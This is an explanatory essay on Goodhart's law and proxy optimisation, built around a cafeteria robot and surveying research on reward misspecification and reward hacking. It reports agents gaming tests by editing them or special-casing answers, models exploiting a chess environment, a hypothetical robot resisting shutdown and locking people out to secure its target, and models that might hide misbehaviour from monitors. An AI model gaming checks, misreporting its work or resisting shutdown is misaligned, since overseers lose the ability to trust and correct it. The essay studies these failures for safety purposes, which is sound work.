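Her answer depends on how little the robot can spend. Suppose the supplier's cheapest ingredients cost $0.20 per serving. The robot then serves 1,429 trays, and total nutrition is 238. The diners do better than they did at the start, when the total was 194, but much worse than they could have done. Minimal Balance holds here, but Actual Balance does not.

Neth defines two *proxy losses* that separate these comparisons. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest achievable true utility minus the true utility from maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* subtracts the same amount from today's true utility. With the 20-cent floor, the ideal loss is 343 − 238 = 105, and the actual loss is 194 − 238 = −44, a gain.

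| Least the robot can spend on ingredients | Servings | Total nutrition | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 2,000 | 0 | 343 | 194 |
| $0.20 | 1,429 | 238 | 105 | −44 |
| $1.00 | 667 | 333 | 0 | −139 |

If the robot must spend at least a dollar per serving, maximising the count gives the best lunch still available. Meals with 71 cents of ingredients would have been slightly better, but the minimum rules them out. The count is no better a measure of nourishment than before, but the robot can now maximise it safely. With a minimum of about 14 cents, the diners would be as well off as they were at the start. With a minimum of 10 cents, total nutrition would be 152, which is worse than if the manager had left the robot switched off.

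Neth uses ideal loss to decide when it is worth finding out the true utility instead of relying on a proxy. Suppose a dietitian could tell the robot exactly how nutrition depends on ingredients. With the 20-cent floor, the manager should hire her if doing so reduces the diners' nutrition by less than 105 units. Actual loss helps the manager decide whether to use the robot at all. A manager who considered only actual loss would be satisfied with the 20-cent meals and might never learn that the same money could have bought over 40 per cent more nutrition.

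### Naming every feature

Adding ingredients to the score doesn't necessarily stop the robot from serving empty trays, even though all the harm so far has come from leaving them out. Suppose the score is now the number of servings plus the number of dollars spent on ingredients for each serving, with that spending capped at $3.50 per serving. The original lunch scores 253.5, while 2,000 empty trays score 2,000, because spending an extra dollar on ingredients for every serving raises the score only as much as adding a single tray.

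In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies of this kind, which they call *tradeoff proxies*. A tradeoff proxy includes every feature people care about and rises with each one, but it may trade one for another at the wrong rate.

Cross and colleagues' theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which one feature can rise only if another falls. In the cafeteria, these are the lunches that use the whole budget. They prove that, if the achievable amounts of each feature are limited, every point on the frontier is the best state according to some tradeoff proxy. So if the frontier includes a terrible state, some tradeoff proxy leads a powerful enough optimiser there. They prove this by constructing, for each point on the frontier, a surface of equal scores that touches the achievable states only at that point.

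The research illustrates this with a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals. Its developers trained it to care about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. More expensive ingredients mean fewer meals but happier customers. The frontier of possible tradeoffs extends to the point where the agent gives up customer satisfaction completely to serve more meals, and some tradeoff proxy is highest there. A plain-language post about the research, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, adds that people value much more than these two features. An agent that cared only about them might fund the robbery of a wealthier restaurant.

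A tradeoff proxy names every feature, so a robot that maximises it will end up on the frontier. The robot therefore has no reason to waste resources, for example by burning food. But 2,000 empty trays are also on the frontier, so avoiding waste does not ensure that anyone in the cafeteria is fed.

Cross and colleagues also considered machines that must pass a test of how closely their values agree with people's. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which together have four possible settings. The agent values three of the settings exactly as people do. The fourth makes two trains crash, and the agent values it most highly. This agent would pass a test that tolerates disagreement about one setting in four.

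A stricter test would catch it, but Cross and colleagues prove that when states of the world vary continuously, some catastrophic proxies pass even an extremely strict test of this sort. Roughly, such a proxy matches people's own values except for a very narrow spike added at the worst possible state. The machine then agrees closely with people almost everywhere, but a powerful optimiser will bring about that worst state. This is an extreme version of extremal Goodhart, because ordinary samples would almost never include a state where the machine and people disagree badly.

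A limit on the largest error would be more useful. Suppose the robot's estimate of total nutrition is off by at most 20 units for every possible lunch. The lunch it rates highest can then be at most 40 units worse than the best one, because the robot can overrate its choice by 20 and underrate the best lunch by 20. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* accepts that limits like this rule out the most severe cases, but questions whether anyone could guarantee one in practice. A change that affects only a small set of possible lunches can greatly increase the largest error, so the guarantee would have to cover lunches that nobody has cooked.

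Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the proxy with the spike as "not particularly natural". To estimate the likelihood, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. They point out that assuming simpler proxies are more likely does not settle this, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe a proxy, and the choice of language can make a given proxy's estimated probability as large or as small as one likes. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* applies the same point to the probability of catastrophe.

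The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is stronger in this respect because it applies to what a capable enough agent would do with any proxy that is not astronomically detailed. The theorems of Cross and colleagues are about the worst proxy that could pass a test.

### What a wrong weight costs

A model that allows only simple errors is more reassuring. Suppose a household asks an agent to divide its shopping budget between bread and vegetables. Each good has a weight for how much it matters, and the weights add up to 1. The household's utility is the sum, over the goods, of the good's weight times the natural logarithm of its share of the budget. The best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights, so if bread and vegetables matter equally, the agent should spend half the money on each.

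An agent with the wrong weights will divide the money according to those instead. If *w* is the true weight of a good and *v* is the weight the agent uses, the household loses

loss = sum of *w* × ln(*w* / *v*) over all the goods.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between two sets of weights. Because utility is logarithmic, each loss is equivalent to cutting the household's budget by a fixed percentage. The true weights in the table are 50/50.

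| Weights the agent uses | Loss of utility | Equivalent cut in the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60/40 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 90/10 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 99/1 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 100/0 | No limit | 100% |

With weights of 60/40, the household gains 0.09 from the extra bread and loses 0.11 from having fewer vegetables, so it is only 0.02 worse off. Small errors do little harm because moving money between the goods makes very little difference close to the best plan. But if the agent buys no vegetables at all, no amount of bread makes up for it.

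In this model, naming every feature helps a great deal, even if the weights are only roughly right, but larger errors are more dangerous. Simulations of the model generated 1,000 random spending plans and ranked them using weights with random errors. When a typical weight was wrong by a factor of about 3, plans with higher scores were better on average, all the way to the top. When the typical factor was about 20, the best plans were around the 95th percentile of scores, and plans above that got sharply worse.

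Similarly, in the budget example, suppose the robot tries to maximise total nutrition but underestimates how much food a serving needs. A dollar of ingredients actually provides half of a perfect meal's nutrition. If the robot thinks 50 cents is enough to provide that half, it serves 1,000 trays with 50 cents of ingredients each, and total nutrition is 333, only 10 below the maximum. If it thinks 1 cent is enough, it serves 1,752 trays with 7 cents of ingredients each, and total nutrition is 116, below the 194 at the start.

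The loss from forgetting a good is unlimited because the logarithm falls to minus infinity as spending on that good approaches zero. This assumes that a household needs every good to survive, which is right for water but not for vegetables, since a household can manage without them for a day. In the cafeteria, the ideal loss is at most 343. The loss from forgetting a feature therefore depends on how bad it is to have none of it, much as Actual Balance depends on how bad things are when the feature is at its minimum.

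The logarithmic model does not contradict Cross and colleagues, since the household's agent can be wrong only about the weights, while a tradeoff proxy can have any shape that rises with every feature. How much the manager should worry about a robot that knows all the features depends on which of these errors the robot is likely to make.

In her essay *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace guesses that machines which learn their values will make relatively mild errors. She compares leaving consciousness out of a list of good things to leaving nostrils out of a description of a face. A person writing such a description could easily make that mistake. A modern machine-learning system may also have an imperfect impression of a face, but most of the time that impression will look very much like a face. By analogy, she expects slightly wrong learned values to preserve much more of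 what matters than values that someone has tried to write down.

This seems right about omissions, but a machine that maximises what it has learned will still tend to select unusual cases. A robot trained on thousands of ordinary lunches would be unlikely to omit the ingredients from a meal, but it would have seen few meals with only 7 cents' worth and would have to estimate from little data how nourishing they were.

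## Whether a more capable optimiser does more harm

During its day in the kitchen, the robot found several ways to raise its count, and a less capable robot would have missed some of them. This suggests that a bad measure becomes more dangerous as the machine pursuing it becomes more capable. The argument has four premises:

1. The machine pursues the measure.
2. Some of its options raise the measure without bringing about the intended outcome.
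3. Some of these options score higher than every honest option, meaning one that raises the measure by bringing about the outcome.
4. Greater capability brings more of them within reach.

The conclusion is that the loss grows as the optimiser becomes more capable. Suppose 250 people come to lunch and the robot can raise the serving count in four ways (these figures are also invented).

| Option | What the robot has to discover | Servings counted | What the diners get |
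| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook faster | How to plate food before the rush | 250 | 100 kg of food |
| Shrink the portions | That half a portion still counts | 400 | 80 kg of food |
| Hand out empty trays | That the sensor doesn't weigh the trays | 2,000 | Nothing |
| Alter the counter | Where the counter keeps its total | 1,000,000 | Anything from a full lunch to nothing |

A weak robot finds only the first two options and halves the portions, so the diners get a fifth less food than they could have had. A stronger robot with the same goal discovers that the sensor doesn't weigh the trays, and nobody gets lunch.

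Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, separates a system's goals from its abilities with the example of a crude chess program. If the program loses to mediocre players, it may have the right goal and simply be bad at chess. The weak robot, by contrast, has the wrong goal but serves edible lunches because it isn't good enough at raising the count to do anything worse. A manager who tested it for a year would learn little about how the stronger robot would behave. Dung expects the risk to grow with capability because a more capable system can do more harm if its goals are wrong, and because giving it the right goals is likely to be harder.

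Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that a capable enough robot will abandon the honest options, not that every further gain in ability makes the diners worse off. A robot that can set the counter to a million no longer needs to fool the sensor with empty trays. It might serve ordinary lunches or none, since its count would be the same, so the diners could do better with it than with a robot that can only fool the sensor.

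### Whether a trained robot pursues its count

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, dispute the premise that a trained machine pursues its measure. They call the common belief that training yields a model which satisfies its specified objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", and argue that it is false in practice because of three kinds of error:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

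Suppose the robot learns its job by earning a point for every tray. Its neural network may be too small to represent the best way of earning points, which is approximation error. It practises on a limited sample of days, perhaps without any power cuts or coach parties, which leads to estimation error. Training also stops before it has found the best behaviour the network could represent, which is optimisation error. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero.

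Approximation and optimisation error may help the manager, since a robot that maximises the count only roughly might never get as far as empty trays. But larger networks and longer training reduce both errors, so the premise that the robot maximises the count becomes more accurate as machines become more capable. Estimation error is different because it changes what the robot learns to aim at, as happened to the agent that learned to follow its partner instead of visiting the spheres in order. Maier and colleagues expect such failures to persist however much models and datasets grow, because many different rules fit any finite set of examples.

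They treat the shortfall as a second source of error, on top of a badly chosen measure, and conclude that it makes matters worse. Even if the manager wrote down a perfect measure of nourishment, training would still produce a robot that pursued something slightly different, and strong optimisation could then widen the difference.

That is bad for a manager with a perfect measure, but it could help or hurt one who counts trays. A robot that practised in a kitchen where every tray had food on it might learn to serve food to people in the queue, which is a better goal than the one she gave it. Maier and colleagues call the most harmful form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default", partly because nobody can observe how thick the tail of the error is. This is a reason for caution, but we can't infer from it how often a trained system will do serious harm.

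### When honest work scores as well

The premise that some options raise the count without feeding anyone is hard to dispute, since half-portions already do this. Whether such options produce a higher count than every honest one depends much more on the job. In the cafeteria, only 250 people want lunch, which limits the number of honest servings, but no similar limit applies to empty trays.

Many tasks given to AI systems are instead marked pass or fail, so a computer program that fools the tests scores the same as a correct one. An agent that can write the correct program gains no extra score by cheating, although cheating may take less effort. Greater capability therefore helps an agent find ways to fool the tests, but also makes it less likely to need them.

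Maier and colleagues cite a chess experiment that seems to show that a more capable optimiser does more harm. Researchers instructed AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess program. The models often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win, but they did so after inferring that the opponent was too strong to beat legally. A model that was better at chess might have won within the rules.

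### A theorem in which incompetence is safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* states the argument about capability mathematically. It compares an agent that knows nothing about the world or what people want with one that knows the world thoroughly but maximises an arbitrary reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network is an example of the first, and will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels of performance.

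To avoid catastrophe, the agent's measure must carry enough information to pick out an acceptable outcome. One such outcome isn't enough, because it may turn out to be unattainable. If the manager described one perfect dinner and the supplier had no fish, the robot would need to know what else she would accept. In the simplest case, the theorem says

bits of information needed ≥ *D* / *a*

where *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probabilities: how often the manager requires the result to be acceptable, and how often an arbitrary outcome would be.

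Suppose 1 in 100 arbitrary outcomes is acceptable, the manager requires success at least half the time, and *a* is one in a million. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and she must convey at least 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical phone photo. The requirement becomes astronomical only with more extreme figures. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains a company's software. Describing a single possible future might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of futures.

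The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. That is false of lunches, since anyone who learns that 300 grams of fish is acceptable can guess that 310 grams is too. The paper considers one kind of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. It argues that this wouldn't help much if the outcomes in each group were about equally attainable, and leaves other kinds to future work. It is therefore unclear how far the result applies to a machine that has learned a great deal about people's preferences.

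Another of its examples shows why the danger comes from competence. An electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing the number of outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor's reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which risks a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get the company to accept a code change.

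Claims about extreme optimisation may not apply to the machines people are likely to build. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true, and stress that it leaves open how much optimisation would be needed. The manager could accept the hypothesis and still not know whether next year's robot will be more dangerous than this year's.

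Kovarik and colleagues also list features that a model must have to be informative about their argument. One is that virtually any part of the machine's environment can be modified or dismantled. A simulated cafeteria with an unchangeable counter fails this condition, so it cannot show whether a robot would alter the counter. Many simple experiments have this limitation, although they can still show what happens as an agent improves within fixed rules.

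### Larger networks and a stopped car

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They increased the agents' capability mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large, depending on the setting. They then compared the flawed reward (the proxy) with a "true" reward that represented what people wanted.

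In one traffic simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road, so the motorway traffic no longer had to slow down. Average speed rose because the moving cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, but average commute time also rose because the stopped cars made no progress.

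Pan and colleagues call a sudden change of this kind a *phase transition*. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell abruptly. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would not have predicted the drop. The manager could make the same mistake, because she could not tell from a gradual reduction in portions that the robot was about to discover the sensor's weakness. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have helped her either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases tested.

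The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and scores points. One proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better and survived longer. They scored more points by passing checkpoints, even though they shot less. Greater skill at the proxy was also greater skill at the game. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of a level.)

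The pattern fits the earlier comparison between forgetting vegetables and giving them slightly the wrong weight. Four of the nine proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong relative importance, and only one of those lowered the true reward. The other five changed which considerations counted or measured one of them in too few places, and four of those lowered it. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. The result also depends on how an agent becomes more capable. In Riverraid, underpenalising jerky movement seemed harmless as networks grew but eventually lowered the true reward when the agent trained for longer.

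Some of the harm is debatable. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient who can't easily afford it. In the COVID simulation, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many health officials would be pleased with such a policy, but it did badly on the true reward because that also included the political damage from imposing rules before the public could see a reason for them.

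Pan and colleagues chose the flawed rewards themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. Their networks were also tiny by current standards, and one they trusted as a safe baseline had a single hidden layer of four units. The experiments show that greater capability can make a flawed reward suddenly much more harmful, but not that it usually does.

### The gold score

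*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the effect of optimisation pressure on language models more precisely. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained and checked smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgements of about 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold model scored the same answers.

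The gold score rose at first and then fell. Its curve depended on whether the researchers kept the highest-scoring of many answers or trained the language model itself on the proxy's score (reinforcement learning). If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the optimised one, the curves are

best of many answers: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

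The gold score starts at zero. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. When the method keeps the best of many answers, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and would return to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it would return to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks when the best of about 1,400 answers is picked, and the whole gain is lost at about 200 billion. Choosing among answers is therefore a fairly gentle form of optimisation, although the gold score can start falling long before the gain disappears. The researchers proposed this curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

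Larger proxy models achieved higher gold scores, and so did proxies trained on more comparisons. A more capable judge therefore helped. But according to the simple argument, if the model being judged is more capable, it should find the proxy's errors sooner and exploit them more.

The researchers tested this with language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the prediction failed. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but it didn't exploit the proxy more. One explanation they suggest is that a larger model may be better at imitating the human examples it learned from.

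This counts against the idea that greater ability always lets an optimiser exploit more of a measure's flaws. But the paper compares only two model sizes, and it says that a trend might appear with more. Neither model was capable enough to manipulate the judge deliberately.

The two studies may differ because Pan and colleagues' agents learned their behaviour from reward, whereas these language models had already learned to write from human text. Neither study tested that explanation. The results suggest that "capability" is too broad a word for the argument, because optimising a fixed proxy harder eventually did harm in both studies, but a larger model did more harm in only one.

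### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Current language models can act as *agents*, carrying out long tasks such as repairing a program, and developers often check the work with automatic tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat on such tests. The researchers took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer for a particular input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Agents were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass the altered tests only by ignoring the purpose of the task.

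OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of these impossible tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software, when the researchers had altered one expected answer. It passed 54 per cent when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the tasks with one altered answer. Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned a special answer, or changed how the program compared two values so that they always counted as equal.

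On the SWE-bench tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, as the simple argument predicts. But no honest option could pass the tests, so the best-scoring options were dishonest by design. The experiment also counted cheating only when it worked. A weak model that tried to fool the tests and failed would get the same score as one that reported the problem. Part of the difference between weak and strong models may therefore be due to skill at cheating rather than willingness.

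Changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. On similar SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues let agents flag the problem for a human and end the task. This reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 per cent, but helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 was equally capable in all these runs, so its capability alone can't explain how often it cheated.

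An agent also needs an opportunity to discover a cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten consecutive games of the word-guessing game Wordle. They could remember earlier games and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover the cheat, but a model that had cheated once was almost certain to do so again. If this applies more widely, a short trial may underestimate how much a machine will cheat. A robot that runs the kitchen for a year has many more chances to discover that the sensor accepts empty trays than one on trial for a week.

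*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut. The share of runs that ended in reward hacking ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and five of the seven agents exceeded 50 per cent. The agents took shortcuts less often when the dataset was larger, which the paper attributes to honest solutions becoming easier to find. If so, an agent's behaviour depends partly on how hard honest work is compared with cheating, as the chess example suggests.

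Telling the agents to produce valid solutions reduced reward hacking by about 6 percentage points on average, much less than the change of prompt had reduced it for GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro reward hacked 8.3 points more often when given this instruction. A prompt that works very well for one model and task may therefore do little for another.

### Models that cheat less

Other tests found the opposite relationship between capability and cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 86.2 and 88.5 per cent of tasks and never used an exploit. Three models with lower success rates, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o, used exploits in just under 1 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9 per cent.

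That last figure probably has more to do with training than with general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model that did not have the same reinforcement learning and used exploits in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from a single family of models, but the result fits Byrnes's prediction that training on tasks that a program can grade would erode the decent habits language models learn from human text.

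*EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less on coding problems as they became more capable, and less over time. But the problems stayed the same, and a better model can solve more of them honestly, so it has less reason to cheat. Harder problems might bring the cheating back.

Zhong and colleagues gave models tasks that had no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is older and less capable. They can't have done this by solving more tasks honestly, so something else must have changed, most likely their training. OpenAI's models showed less improvement of this kind.

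Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, but its successor, Opus 4.6, had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*, so newer models can't be assumed to be generally honest. The two tests' tasks and shortcuts differ too much for these figures to show whether Opus 4.6 is worse than Opus 4.5. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because models differ in training, prompting and architecture as well as size.

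A more capable agent could do more damage by exploiting a flawed measure, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it will usually choose to. Much depends on how the agent was trained and whether it can score well honestly. The cafeteria robot is close to the worst case on both counts, because it learned from a tray count and, once 250 people have eaten, it can raise that count only by dishonest means.

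### When cheating obscures capability

These comparisons also assume that researchers know how capable each model is, and cheating makes that harder to measure. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

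| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for beating the test. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but notes that prompts and task instructions can affect the rate.

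Agents have also tried to game their tests outside such controlled comparisons. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents involved in the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had spent a long time trying to get a scorer to accept their cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

A fall in detected cheating could mean that future models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Similarly, if the manager told the robot off about the guard's trays and then found his desk clear on every visit,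 she wouldn't know whether the robot had stopped leaving trays there or was hiding them from her.

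## What can be done besides writing a better count

The manager will probably respond to the trays on the guard's desk by making a rule against leaving them there. Rules like this are easy to make and do some good, but a few examples will show where they stop working.

### Three patches

On the first morning, she requires every tray to hold at least 600 kilocalories, which puts an end to empty trays. But the cheapest calories in the supplier's catalogue come from rice and oil, and 200 grams of boiled rice with three tablespoons of oil has about 620 kilocalories. The robot goes back to serving half-portions, which contain little besides starch and fat.

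On the second morning, she tells the robot to count only trays that somebody eats, which it checks with a camera that detects empty plates at the return hatch. The robot no longer has any reason to visit the guard, but it now has a reason to put a bin beside the hatch, so that diners scrape off what they don't want before their plates reach the camera. Even if a better camera stopped that, the robot would still gain by serving whatever people finish most readily, which in Schwartz's study meant potatoes rather than broccoli.

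On the third morning, she counts each diner only once per sitting, so two half-portions no longer score more than one whole portion. But the patch leaves the 150 people who are still hungry after 200 grams worse off than they were without it, because the robot now gains nothing by giving them a second tray. The robot can still raise its count by finding new diners, including people who have already had lunch at home.

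The patches help. Oily rice is better than an empty tray, and the calorie minimum, like the ingredient floor in the budget example, limits how bad a tray can get. But the patched score still leaves out vitamins, among other things, and a robot with a fixed budget will save money on whatever the score leaves out. A contract with a caterer has similar gaps, which custom and the courts help to fill.

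How well patching works for her depends on how many other ways the robot has to raise the count. If it controls only the menu and the portion size, a dozen rules might block nearly all of them. She also writes each rule after seeing the failure it forbids, which is tolerable when the failure is one bad lunch.

### A target with an end

"Serve 250 meals" looks safer than "serve as many as possible" because the robot can finish. It also escapes the theorem about unmentioned features, which applies only to scores that keep rising. With a budget of $1,000, 250 servings leave $3.50 each for ingredients, and the robot has no reason to cut that to make a 251st serving. (It has no reason to spend the money well either, since 250 empty trays would meet the target too.)

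The robot can keep working past its target if it isn't certain that it has reached it. Soares used the broom from *Fantasia* to explain this. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, with no credit for filling a second one. If it maximises its expected score, it maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, and it can nearly always raise that probability a little. Even when it is 99.9 per cent sure, it will fetch more water in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

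The cafeteria robot has the same problem if its sensor misses one tray in a hundred at random. If it hands out exactly 250 trays, the chance that the sensor registers all of them is only 8 per cent. With 255 trays, the chance of registering at least 250 is about 96 per cent, and with 260 it is about 99.99 per cent. A person would stop there, but a robot that maximises the probability continues, because the 261st tray still raises it slightly. When further trays add too little, the robot may raise the probability more by guarding the sensor or locking the kitchen door so that nobody can interrupt. It would miss the target if it were switched off early, so it also has a reason to keep the manager away from the switch.

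She could subtract a little from the score for every tray used, so that the 261st lowers the total. That would limit the number of trays, but it wouldn't stop the robot from locking a door, because that uses no trays.

She could also tell the robot to accept any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success. Decision theorists call a machine that settles for "good enough" a *satisficer*. It doesn't need an extreme plan but could still choose one, since the plan with the locked door also passes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises research by Jessica Taylor, describes a related objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job because maximising is a very effective way of doing well enough.

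### More than one measure

The manager could instead score the robot on several things, such as trays delivered, the weight of food eaten and the diners' ratings. If she adds these up, a huge number of trays can make up for failing on the other two. She could prevent this by scoring each from 0 to 10 and using the lowest as the robot's overall score, so that it must do reasonably well on all three to get a good score.

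Neth mentions that machine-learning researchers use sets of proxies in this way, but points out that a set can still miss features that nobody can measure. The evening's rice and gravy would score well on all three of the manager's measures, because the robot served 500 trays, the diners ate full portions, and plenty of people like gravy. Extra measures help most when they fail in different ways, so three measures that all leave out vitamins protect the diners from a lack of them no better than one does.

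### Changing the count as the kitchen changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two possible solutions to the problem their theorem identifies with unmentioned features. One is to prevent the robot from changing the features its proxy leaves out. If the robot must keep ingredients at $3.50 per tray, any extra serving is a real gain. In the budget example this robot achieves nothing, because 250 such servings already use up the $1,000. In a kitchen with some slack, it could help by plating the food early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of features unchanged.

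The other option is to let the manager replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee that she avoids a loss, because between two checks the robot could destroy a huge amount of something she cares about for a tiny increase in its score. She could only be sure by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. It may give up a feature missing from the proxy, but only to get more of one the proxy includes.

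They then define the *sensitivity* of a feature:

sensitivity = extra true utility from a small increase ÷ extra resources the increase uses

The last two columns of the budget table showed sensitivities, which started at 0.19 for servings and 0.05 for ingredients. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy consists of the features with the highest sensitivities, an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the robot stays close to where it started. The manager can then look again and choose a new proxy.

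In the cafeteria, she begins by asking for more servings. At 500 trays, with $1.50 of ingredients on each, total nutrition has risen from 194 to 300 and servings still have the higher sensitivity (0.30 against 0.16). At about 828 trays the two are equal, and she tells the robot to stop. If it overshoots to 1,429, ingredients have become the more sensitive feature, so she asks for better ingredients instead. She ends up with the best lunch the budget allows, although the robot never had a goal that included both features. (This nutrition formula doesn't meet all the technical conditions of the proof, but the procedure works for it anyway.)

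The robot must act slowly relative to how often she checks on it, and it must let her change its goal. If it can go from 250 trays to 2,000 between checks, the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their best result by combining the two approaches. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive features, and the robot keeps all the others unchanged. Under their assumptions, this reaches the best achievable state.

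Neth replies that the manager needed a proxy because she lacked the measurements this procedure requires. She can work out 0.19 and 0.05 only because the example comes with a formula for nutrition. In general, she would have to measure every feature, since any of them might belong in the proxy at some stage, and how strongly true utility responds to each.

This objection to the full result is convincing, but a weaker version of the result still holds. In a kitchen with two features, the manager needs to know only which one to spend the next dollar on. A dietitian may well be able to tell that the diners now need better food more than extra food, without putting a number on either. Neth himself accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes avoid failure.

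### Stopping early

In the experiments with a gold reward model, answers improved up to a peak and then got worse. Anyone watching the gold score would have known to stop at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for deciding when to stop without seeing the gold score.

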